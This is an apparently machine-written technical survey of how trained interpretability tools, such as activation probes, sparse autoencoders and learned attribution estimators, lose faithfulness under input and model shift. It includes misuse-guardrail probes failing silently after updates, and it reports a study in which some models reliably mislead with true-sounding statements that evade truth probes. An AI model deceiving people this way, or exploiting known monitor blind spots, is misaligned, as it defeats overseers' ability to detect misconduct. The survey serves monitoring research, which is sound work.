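# Distribution shift in trained interpretability tools: probes, sparse dictionaries and learned explainers

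## What the trained tools do and what it means for one to stop being faithful

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Some methods need no training, such as switching off one part of the network and recording how the output changes. Others are small models that must first be fitted to data. Probes classify the network's internal state, sparse dictionaries break that state into a list of features, and learned explainers imitate either the network itself or a slower method of explaining it.

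A trained interpretability tool is fitted to work on a chosen body of text run through one version of one network. *Distribution shift* is the usual name for a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it later receives. For an interpretability tool, this mismatch can arise from a change in the text, the network, or both after fitting.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer has an attention module, which mostly moves information between token positions, and a block called an MLP, which transforms each position on its own. Both add their output to the vector and leave the earlier contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues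 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

and call this running total the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an *activation*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, an activation is 4,096 numbers long, so a document of a thousand tokens yields a thousand such lists at every layer. Reading them one number at a time rarely helps, since single neurons often respond to several concepts with nothing obvious in common. Hence the trained tools.

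### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that one team first trains the network for its own task, and the probe's builder then, in a separate step, treats it as a fixed source of activations.

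*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains probes. Researchers pass labelled prompts through the language model, collect the activations at one layer near the middle, and fit the probe so that its scores match the labels. The simplest version multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and averages the result over all the tokens of the prompt. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses only the activation at the prompt's last token. Such choices are as much a part of the tool as its weights.

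The system flags any prompt that scores above a *threshold*. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on a separate validation set by adding up weighted errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on an innocent question about security 2. The threshold therefore reflects a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and it was chosen for one set of scores. Once the probe is in use, its weights, layer, way of combining tokens and threshold all stay fixed. A tool of any kind is *frozen* if its fitted parts stay the same while the inputs or the network change.

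### Sparse dictionaries

Fitting a probe takes labels, and the builder has to know in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs only activations, collected while the network runs over a large body of text. It has two halves. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list h, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

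h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training favours accurate rebuilding with as few non-zero entries as possible. Each entry of h is a *latent*, which is active or inactive on a given token. Each latent has one direction in the decoder, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a dictionary published by the company Goodfire. It has 65,536 latents for the 4,096 numbers at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on chat conversations.

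The latents come without names. Usually, as Karvonen and colleagues describe, a language model looks at passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share. To test the description, the language model then uses it alone to predict which new passages will activate the latent. A dictionary in use therefore consists of an encoder, a decoder and a list of descriptions, and the descriptions depend on which passages the describing model saw. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) classes the SAE as a replacement network, whose features researchers read as a proxy for the model being studied. This reading depends on how well the SAE fits that model.

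### Surrogate explainers and learned attribution estimators

A *surrogate explainer* is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, including its wrong answers. People then read the simple model's rules as an account of the complicated model.

Attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its share in the output. A popular choice is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a bank should approve a loan. It gives 0.1 given neither income nor debts, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debts alone and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.5. Debts add 0.2 or 0.4, so their score is 0.3. The two scores sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. This takes four evaluations of the model with two features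 but more than a million with twenty, because the formula covers every subset of the features. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, samples some of the subsets, but it still solves a new fitting problem for every input.

A *learned attribution estimator* replaces that work with a network trained to output all the scores in a single pass. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains its estimator on inputs from a dataset and the model's predictions when some features are hidden. Most models cannot take inputs with missing features, so by default FastSHAP first fits a surrogate that imitates the model on partly masked inputs, then trains the estimator against the surrogate. The surrogate and the estimator then stay fixed, and both are fitted to one dataset and one version of the model.

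### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, or how convincing people find the interpretation, and argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any interpretation simplifies and will go wrong somewhere. But nobody can observe a reasoning process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers therefore rely on proxies, and that different proxies can lead to different verdicts.

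From here on, we call a tool that has passed validation *faithful* as long as it still reports what it was validated to report about the model it is reading. Faithfulness in this narrower sense can be measured, and what it involves depends on the tool.

A probe is faithful as long as texts with the property it was trained to detect still score higher than texts without it, about as reliably as they did at validation. If the probe has a threshold, its error rates should also stay close to their validation values. Belinkov points out that a probe can succeed by detecting information that the network holds but never uses, so a faithful probe may not explain why the network acted as it did.

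A sparse dictionary can stop being faithful in two ways, and either can happen without the other. It can stop reconstructing activations well, or its latents can change meaning, as when a latent described as "legal language" is no longer active on legal language or becomes active on other text.

An attribution estimator is judged against the slow computation it replaces, run on the current model and input. A surrogate explainer is judged by what Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model reach the same decision.

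A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, even when the model is wrong about the world. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method must explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, so the evaluation should not use the correct answers. Suppose the loan model has learned a prejudice against certain postcodes. An estimator that gives the postcode a large score is faithful, and the fault is in the model. If the estimator gave the large score to income instead, its output would look more sensible but would be false.

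It is harder to tell whether a probe has stopped being faithful, because the labels used to test it describe the text, not the network's state. When a frozen probe does badly on new material, the network may still represent the property in a form the probe misses, or it may no longer represent it. Training a fresh probe on the new activations helps distinguish these cases. If the fresh probe does well, the activations still contain the information.

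### Input shift and model shift

If φ_M(x) is the activation that model M produces on text x, a linear probe's score is w · φ_M(x) + b. Freezing the probe fixes w and b, so the score can change only if M or x changes.

*Input shift* is a change in x, where the texts, tasks or domains are new but the model is the same. A typical case is a probe trained on short questions that later receives long documents, which is the case that most concerned Kramár and colleagues. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses a finer division from statistics. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps its correct label. In label shift, the share of positive cases changes, but positive cases still look the same. A sudden wave of attacks would be label shift for a misuse probe.

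*Model shift* is a change in M. Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant (trains it further) on customer-service conversations but keeps using the old probe. Even on identical prompts, the activations would differ from those before fine-tuning. Duan defines an update as an operation that keeps the architecture but changes the weights or the numerical precision. Examples include fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory.

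The same distinction applies to the other tools. The two shifts often occur together because people use new models in new ways, so an experimenter has to hold one fixed to study the other.

### AUROC, thresholds and operating points

The table shows a probe's scores on ten invented prompts, five harmful and five benign, before and after a model update. The threshold stays at 0.50. For simplicity, the update raises every score by 0.10.

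| Prompt | True label | Score before | Flagged before | Score after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.88 | yes | 0.98 | yes |
| 2 | harmful | 0.79 | yes | 0.89 | yes |
| 3 | harmful | 0.70 | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| 4 | harmful | 0.62 | yes | 0.72 | yes |
| 5 | benign | 0.55 | yes | 0.65 | yes |
| 6 | benign | 0.46 | no | 0.56 | yes |
| 7 | harmful | 0.43 | no | 0.53 | yes |
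| 8 | benign | 0.41 | no | 0.51 | yes |
| 9 | benign | 0.24 | no | 0.34 | no |
| 10 | benign | 0.12 | no | 0.22 | no |

Before the update, the probe flags four of the five harmful prompts, a *true-positive rate* (or recall) of 80%. It also flags one of the five benign prompts, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. The *operating point* is this pair of rates at the threshold in use.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. Google's *Classification*, a tutorial for developers, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Five positive and five benign prompts make 25 pairs. Prompts 1 to 4 rank above all five benign prompts, which gives 20 correctly ordered pairs. Prompt 7, the other positive, ranks above prompts 8, 9 and 10 but below 5 and 6, which adds three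 more. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a random one gives 0.5 on average.

The update doesn't change the order of the prompts, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60%. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) say a guardrail *fails closed* when its false-positive rate at the frozen threshold at least doubles, and *fails open* when the rate falls to half or less. The probe in the table fails closed. If the update had instead lowered every score by 0.15, the false-positive rate would have dropped to zero, the probe would have missed one more harmful prompt, and the AUROC would still have been 0.92.

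Figures such as "recall at a 1% false-positive rate", which Duan records alongside AUROC, can also mislead, because the evaluator picks whichever threshold gives that rate on the data at hand. In the table, recall at a 20% false-positive rate is 80% both before and after the shift, but only because the evaluator would have moved the threshold to about 0.60, whereas a deployed probe keeps its threshold of 0.50.

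A frozen tool is *stale* when its measured performance has fallen past a stated limit after a model shift. The limit is a convention. Duan counts a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. The probe in the table is not stale by either criterion. *Revalidation* means measuring a frozen tool again on the current inputs and model, and this example is a reason to include the operating point.

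### Explained variance and loss recovered

*Explained variance* is 1 minus the ratio of a dictionary's squared reconstruction error to the activations' squared deviation from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, a dictionary that returns the mean activation for every token scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes how to compute *loss recovered*. The model runs on the same text three times, using the original activations at the chosen layer, then their reconstructions, then zeros. Each run gives a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the score is (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.96, meaning the reconstructions avoid 96% of the increase in loss that zeroing the layer causes.

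Neither figure measures how accurate the descriptions of the latents are. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly and still offer no insight into the model.

### Why the failure is silent

Ordinary software often stops when something is wrong. A function that expects a date and receives a name produces an error, which alerts someone to the problem. Rabanser and colleagues observe that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently instead. Trained interpretability tools do too. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, so it returns a score for any list of numbers of the right length. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B still produces lists of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on the original model will run on it even if the scores are no longer accurate. If the model were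 replaced by one with wider activations, the program would crash, which would at least reveal the problem.

Some of the usual signs that a tool is working are also built into its output, so they appear even when it is no longer faithful. Many probes map their scores to the range from 0 to 1, so even a meaningless score looks like a probability. A dictionary returns its active latents with their old descriptions, whether or not those still fit. FastSHAP has an optional last step that spreads any discrepancy evenly over the features, so the scores add up to the correct total even if the estimator has divided it badly.

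Detecting the failure requires comparing the tool's output with a reference, which is missing in daily use. Prompts arrive without labels, and nobody runs the slow Shapley computation that the estimator was trained to avoid. Dictionaries are a partial exception, because anyone with the activations can compute the reconstruction error without labels and see it rise, but that error doesn't show when a latent's description no longer fits.

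## Mathematical analysis: how a frozen probe fails

A frozen linear probe gives a prompt with activation h the score s = w·h + b and flags the prompt if s is at least T. If an update turns h into h + Δ, the score changes by w·Δ. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. The distance the activations have moved is therefore a poor guide to the damage, since a small change along w can do more harm than a large one in another direction. Shire and Kim calculate that in 4,096 dimensions a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 with w, so only about 1% of a random change's length lies along w.

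### Scores that shift or spread

Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the operator sets T to flag the top 1% of them. Then T = μ₀ + 2.326σ₀. If an update changes the mean to μ₁ and the standard deviation to σ₁, the false-positive rate becomes

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z.

| Change in benign scores | (T − μ₁)/σ₁ | False-positive rate |
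|---|---|---|
| None | 2.326 | 1.0% |
| Mean rises by 0.5σ₀ | 1.826 | 3.4% |
| Spread grows by a factor of 1.2 | 1.938 | 2.6% |
| Both | 1.522 | 6.4% |
| Mean falls by 0.5σ₀ | 2.826 | 0.2% |

The stricter the threshold, the more a given upward shift multiplies the false-positive rate, because the tail of a Gaussian thins out quickly. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles a 1% rate, while doubling a 5% rate takes 0.36.

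If harmful prompts have scores with the same spread as harmless ones and a mean 3 standard deviations higher, the probe catches 75% of them before the update. If the update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the probe catches 88% but produces more than three times as many false alarms. Lowering the threshold by the same amount on the old scores would have the same effect.

AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on how the scores rank the prompts. If the update changes every score s to a·s + c, with a positive, then a·s₁ + c exceeds a·s₂ + c exactly when s₁ exceeds s₂, so the AUROC in this example stays at 0.983 for any such a and c.

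If the two classes move by different amounts, the AUROC changes, though often not by much. Suppose the benign scores rise by half a standard deviation and the harmful scores don't change. The gap between them shrinks from 3 standard deviations to 2.5, and the AUROC falls to 0.961. This drop is well under the 0.05 that Duan counts as big, but the false-positive rate more than triples.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tests a shift of this kind on constructed scores for 1,200 examples. A large translation leaves the AUROC at 0.804 but cuts accuracy at the frozen threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, which is close to chance. Varshney contrasts this with *attenuation*, in which the component of the activation that carries the signal shrinks but the noise in other directions does not. Cutting the signal to 0.3 of its size lowers the AUROC to 0.670. Stretching or shrinking the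 whole score, by contrast, scales signal and noise together and preserves the ranking.

A new threshold recovers 91% of the accuracy lost to the large translation but only 17% to 37% of that lost to attenuation, because attenuation damages the ranking of the scores, which no threshold can restore. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends running the same prompts through both models and regressing the new scores on the old. A translation gives a slope of exactly 1 and a new intercept, while the severe attenuation gives a slope of 0.45, with the points scattered around the line.

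Real scores may not be Gaussian, and the Gaussian assumption is weakest in the tail, where a 1% threshold sits. Shire and Kim's two-moment model doesn't need that assumption. It shifts and rescales the benign scores from before the update to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counts how many reach T. Its predictions are within a factor of 1.5 of the measured values for most of the public updates they studied.

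### Rotation

In the cases so far, the probe's direction w has remained a good one. An update can also rotate the line joining the two classes, so that w no longer points along it.

Picture the benign and harmful activations as two round Gaussian clouds of equal size, with standard deviation σ in every direction and centres d′σ apart. The best direction for a probe runs from one centre to the other. A frozen probe at an angle θ to that direction registers only part of the gap, d′σ cos θ. The spread of its scores is still σ, since round clouds are equally wide in every direction. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is then Gaussian, with mean d′σ cos θ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

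AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2).

The table uses d′ = 3. Its last column assumes that the operator has moved the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 1%, so any remaining loss comes from rotation alone.

| Angle | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.983 | 75% |
| 30° | 0.967 | 61% |
| 45° | 0.933 | 42% |
| 60° | 0.856 | 20% |
| 75° | 0.709 | 6% |
| 90° | 0.500 | 1% |

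At 45°, the AUROC has fallen by almost exactly 0.05, which only just meets Duan's threshold for a big drop, but the probe already misses more than half of the harmful prompts. When AUROC is near 1, a given loss of separation between the classes lowers it less. A weaker probe, with d′ = 1.5, starts at an AUROC of 0.856 and would lose 0.08 under the same rotation.

The information is still intact. The clouds are as far apart as before, so a fresh probe along the new line would score 0.983 again. Duan reports that probes retrained on updated activations recover most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning usually preserves the signal but makes the frozen probe less accurate at reading it.

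The cosine rule compares the frozen probe with the best new probe, and the new model may separate the classes better than the old one did. Suppose the class centres used to differ by 3 along one axis and now also differ by 3 along a second axis. The line between them has turned by 45°. A probe on the first axis still has a gap of 3 and an AUROC of 0.983, although a new probe could use a gap of 4.2.

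Real clouds also aren't round, and a fitted probe may not point exactly along the line between the class means. Tsatsos measured how far that line rotated when developers turned base models into chat or reasoning models, and found rotations of 17° to 35°. For the reasoning models, the line rotated by 30° to 35°, so the cosine rule predicts that a frozen probe keeps 82% to 86% of the available separation. The probes kept 88% to 98%. On the chat models, they sometimes kept more than the rule predicts and sometimes less. Tsatsos treats the rule as a reference point, and it would be unwise to retire a probe based on the angle alone.

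Some of a measured angle may also be sampling noise. Varshney derives how closely two estimates of the same direction should agree when each comes from half of the data, n/2 prompts per class, and nothing has changed. The expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/D,

where D is the number of entries in an activation and ρ is the distance between the class means, divided by the spread of a typical entry. On a small Qwen model with 1,536 entries and 89 prompts per class, this gives 0.982, an apparent rotation of 11° in an unchanged model. Storing the weights in 4 bits produced a cosine of 0.965, or about 15°, which Varshney does count as a real rotation because it was clearly below the agreement between halves within the 4-bit model. With 8-bit weights there was no detectable movement.

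### New inputs and a misleading feature

When the input distribution changes but the model does not, each text produces the same activation as before, but the probe can still fail in two different ways.

The mix of activations may change while their relation to the label stays the same. Suppose a probe misclassifies 2% of short prompts and 30% of long ones. If long prompts grow from 10% to 90% of the traffic, its overall error rate rises from 4.8% to 27.2%, even though its error rate for each prompt length is unchanged.

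Alternatively, the relation itself may change, so that the same activation is evidence of harm in one body of text and not in another. Let y be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones, in equal numbers, and let the activation contain two features:

- u = y + noise, where the noise is a standard Gaussian. This feature tracks the harmful content itself.
- v = +1 if the prompt contains alarming words and −1 if it doesn't. In the training text, v agrees with y 95% of the time.

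A probe with s = u + 1.5v and a threshold of zero is close to the best possible on this training text. When v agrees with the label, the probe errs only if the noise is below −2.5 (for a harmful prompt), which happens 0.6% of the time. When v disagrees, it errs 69% of the time. We then apply the same probe to programming questions, where people ask how to kill a process and alarming words are weak evidence of harm.

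| How often v agrees with the label | Accuracy of u + 1.5v | Accuracy of u alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 96% | 84% |
| 50% | 65% | 84% |
| 10% | 38% | 84% |

Validation on held-out text from the training distribution would lead us to choose the probe that fails after the shift. On that text, v raises accuracy from 84% to 96%, and nothing in it shows that the correlation holds only in that distribution.

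In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like a real case. They train probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. A linear probe can do well when trained and tested on the same kind of task, so the activations contain the information. But when they project the activations onto the two directions that best predict correctness on other tasks, right and wrong answers largely overlap. They conclude that the relation between activations and correctness appears to change between datasets.

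### Why no label-free check can certify accuracy

Without further assumptions, an operator cannot certify the probe's accuracy on new, unlabelled prompts, and the two features are enough to show why.

Without labels, the data in the middle row of the last table follow a distribution in which u is an even mixture of two Gaussians, centred on −1 and +1, and v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of u. Two different data-generating processes produce exactly this distribution.

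In world A, the label determines u as before, and v is a coin toss. The probe's accuracy is 65%. In world B, the label always equals v, perhaps because alarming words do mark the harmful prompts in this domain, and u is unrelated to the label. The probe's accuracy is 84%.

Any label-free check uses only the old labelled data, the probe and the new activations. These are the same in both worlds, so the check gives the same estimate in both. An estimate of 65% is 19 points too low in world B, and an estimate of 84% is 19 points too high in world A. The midpoint minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still off by nearly 10 points in both worlds.

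The general proof uses a more extreme pair of worlds. For any new set of activations, every label matches the probe's prediction in one world and is the opposite in the other, so the probe's accuracy is 100% in the first and zero in the second. The worlds differ only in their labels, so a check that doesn't use those labels must certify the probe with the same probability q in both. A check that never certifies wrongly must have q = 0, so it can never certify a probe at all.

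It is reasonable not to expect a world in which every label is reversed, but ruling out such worlds is an assumption about the shift that the unlabelled data cannot supply. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state the limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If nothing restricts the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if, together with the old labelled data and the assumptions, they leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels. Otherwise two relations fit, and some classifier has a different error under each. A particular probe may still happen to have the same accuracy under both.

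An anonymous 2026 manuscript that Shire and Kim cite proves that no recalibration computed from unlabelled scores alone can give correct probabilities after every model update.

### What extra assumptions buy

Each assumption about the shift excludes some of the possible worlds. The two standard ones make accuracy computable.

Under covariate shift, the relation between activations and labels stays the same, so the operator can estimate the new error rate by reweighting the old labelled examples to match the new mix, multiplying each one's error by p_new(h)/p_old(h). The 27.2% in the long-prompt example comes from reweighting the two old error rates in this way. The method needs old examples of everything that now occurs, so it would not work there if validation had included no long prompts.

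Under label shift, only the proportions of harmful and benign prompts change, so the weights become p_new(y)/p_old(y). The operator can estimate the new proportions from unlabelled data.

The same observation can lead to very different conclusions under the two assumptions. Suppose a probe catches 75% of harmful prompts with a 1% false positive rate, half the prompts in its validation set were harmful, and it now flags 4.7% of traffic.

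- If label shift holds, the share of harmful prompts π must satisfy 0.75π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.047. So π is 5%, and the probe errs on 2.2% of prompts.
- If instead a flagged or unflagged prompt is as likely to be harmful as it was in validation, 20% of the unflagged prompts are harmful, and the probe errs on 19%.

Garg and colleagues make the same point with a mixture of two Gaussians, where both explanations fit even the full distribution of unlabelled inputs. A model update could also produce the 4.7% if it raised the false-positive rate to 4% and 1% of traffic were harmful.

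Practical methods make assumptions that are less explicit. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence*, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples below the threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. If a classifier errs on 8% of validation examples and 21% of the new ones fall below the threshold, the estimate is 21%. In their tests on image and text classifiers, the estimates were mostly within about 6 percentage points of the true error rate. When the new data contained kinds of object absent from training, the estimates were off by an average of 7 to 18 points.

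They also prove that the method works in a two-feature model much like the one above if only the strength of the misleading correlation changes. The low-confidence examples lie on both sides of the decision boundary, and in the old data there are as many of them as there are errors. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks, some of the correct low-confidence examples disappear and errors become a larger share of the examples, so the method overestimates accuracy.

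Another family of methods compares classifiers. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate many plausible variants of a classifier's last layer and record how far the most divergent variant departs from the deployed classifier on batches of familiar data. They raise an alarm when the departure on a new batch exceeds nearly all of the recorded values. The method is meant to catch harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones, but its guarantees hold only under stated assumptions about the shift and the true labels. In the two-feature example, the probe u + 1.5v and a probe that uses u alone classify 17% of the training text differently, and 34% of the new text. This increase could be a useful warning, but it is the same in world A and world B, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

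Model shift is the easier case because a prompt that was benign before an update is still benign after it. The operator can run stored labelled prompts through the new model and measure the error rates at T directly. If only benign prompts are available, the Gaussian formula can estimate the new false-positive rate from them, and Shire and Kim propose a check based on this estimate. Either result describes live traffic only if the stored prompts still resemble what users send.

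## Experiments that give a probe new tasks, domains and text lengths

Most published tests of frozen probes under input shift concern truth or correctness, which are easy to label by looking up a fact or comparing an answer with a key. Since 2023, these tests have given conflicting results on how well probes generalize.

### The dispute over truth probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to separate true statements from false ones. Each probe was a small neural network that took as input the activation near the end of a statement such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". The activations came from LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, and the statements covered seven topics. When trained on six topics and tested on the seventh, the probes were right 69% to 97% of the time, which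 looks like good transfer.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, depending on the layer, and accuracy on companies fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would be wrong about every negation whose original it had judged correctly, so its accuracy would fall from 82% to 18%. The measured accuracy on scientific facts was between 18% and the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the original versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic, raised accuracy only to 53–63%.

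Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed an explanation for such failures. In a statement like "The city of Beijing is in China", truth coincides with a second feature, the close association between the two names. The negated statement, "The city of Beijing is not in China", is false, but the names are just as closely associated. This is the two-feature example from the mathematical analysis, with association in place of alarming words. Similarly, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities, but at −0.63 for their negations.

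If this explanation is right, training on statements together with their opposites should help, because truth is the only one of the two features that predicts the label in both. Probes trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" did generalize better when the training data also included "x is smaller than y". When trained on both forms, probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models judged Spanish–English translations, a very different task, with more than 95% accuracy. Model size also mattered. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they shared one direction.

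Marks and Tegmark wrote or selected these statements, and kept most of them so simple that the models almost certainly understood them. They did not test whether a probe can tell if a model has answered a question correctly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict this on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The probes worked well when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, particularly if they used the activation at the answer itself instead of at the end of the response. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the activation at the answer raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.71 to 0.85.

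When the training and test questions came from different datasets, most of the AUROCs were still above 0.5, which suggests a shared signal. But Orgad and colleagues subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.3 became 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether two datasets share information, but it overstates how well a frozen probe would work, because its user would not know that the scores had reversed. They also compared the probes with a simple baseline, the lowest score the model had given to any token of its answer. The transferred probes rarely beat this baseline, and when they did, the two tasks mostly needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense puzzles.

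Later papers also found that probes do not generalize reliably across tasks. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, averaged close to 50% accuracy on eight other datasets. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on different tasks had dissimilar directions and shared few features. A mixture of several probes did not generalize reliably either.

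The positive and negative results may both be correct for the cases they cover. The positive evidence concerns plain assertions and is strongest in larger models. Much of the negative evidence concerns answers given by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, where an error may come from missing knowledge, bad arithmetic or a misread question. Because the two sets of experiments differ in both the kind of text and model size, they cannot show which difference matters more.

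Researchers often use truth probes as lie detectors, which adds another gap between training and use. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that this treats deceiving and lying as the same thing. In experiments on three open models, Berger found that some of the models reliably mislead with statements that are not false. A probe that tracked falsehood perfectly would still be faithful, but it would not flag these statements and so would miss deception its builders care about.

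### ProbeDrift and its five grades of shift

Stacey and colleagues built a test suite called ProbeDrift because earlier studies used such different set-ups that their conclusions were hard to compare. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how good a model's output is, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Three of the six test datasets call for short answers to questions, and the rest call for longer output, either answers to biomedical questions or summaries of news articles. Every probe gets 1,800 training examples, so only their source changes.

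AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, but the quality of a summary is a matter of degree. Stacey and colleagues mostly grade outputs with AlignScore, a small language model's estimate of whether an output agrees factually with a reference answer. They then measure the probe by the *prediction-rejection ratio*, or PRR. Imagine discarding a model's answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates as least reliable, and plotting the average quality of the answers that remain. With a good probe, this average climbs quickly. The ratio compares the area A under the curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

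PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random).

Suppose there are four answers, two right (quality 1) and two wrong (quality 0). The oracle discards the wrong answers first, so its average quality after zero, one, two and three discards is 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.79. Random discarding stays at 0.50 on average. A probe that discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one has averages of 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. Its PRR is its gain over random discarding divided by the oracle's gain, 0.17/0.29, or about 0.57. A perfect probe scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and a negative score is worse than chance.

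The table gives the results for the most robust design overall, a small neural network that takes middle-layer activations averaged over the output. The last row is a baseline that needs no training.

| Training data | Llama, short answers | Llama, long outputs | Gemma, short answers | Gemma, long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
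| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| None (the model's own probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.10 |

The probe loses between 27% and 59% of its score on Llama's short answers and almost all of it on long outputs. The decline isn't steady, though. On both models, the probe does worse on short answers when trained on one dataset of the same task than when trained on several datasets of a different task. Variety in the training data may therefore matter as much as resemblance to the test data, although Stacey and colleagues caution that their grades of shift mix changes of task with changes of domain, length and difficulty.

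Each of these figures comes from a single training run. When the team repeated some of the Llama tests with five random seeds, the average score on a different task fell from 0.30 to 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The decline under shift is therefore real, but small differences within the table and some of the negative scores may be noise. For example, a last-layer probe scored −0.33 on science questions in the single run but averaged −0.02 over five runs.

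#### The untrained baseline

One baseline is the probability the model gave to the answer it produced. Stacey and colleagues compare it with eleven trained methods on short answers, using two models and four kinds of shift. A trained method beats the baseline in only one of the 88 comparisons, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method uses the model's probability as one of its inputs. Even on familiar data, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline only for Llama, not for Gemma.

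Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found something similar without any distribution shift. On trivia questions, a model's output confidence predicted its errors better than their probes did in all of the larger models they tried. In their view, a probe's remaining advantage is that it can give a warning before the model has written anything.

On long outputs, however, the model's probability doesn't help either. Its PRR is slightly below zero for both models, so a probe that beats it may still be nearly useless.

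#### Choices that only matter after the shift

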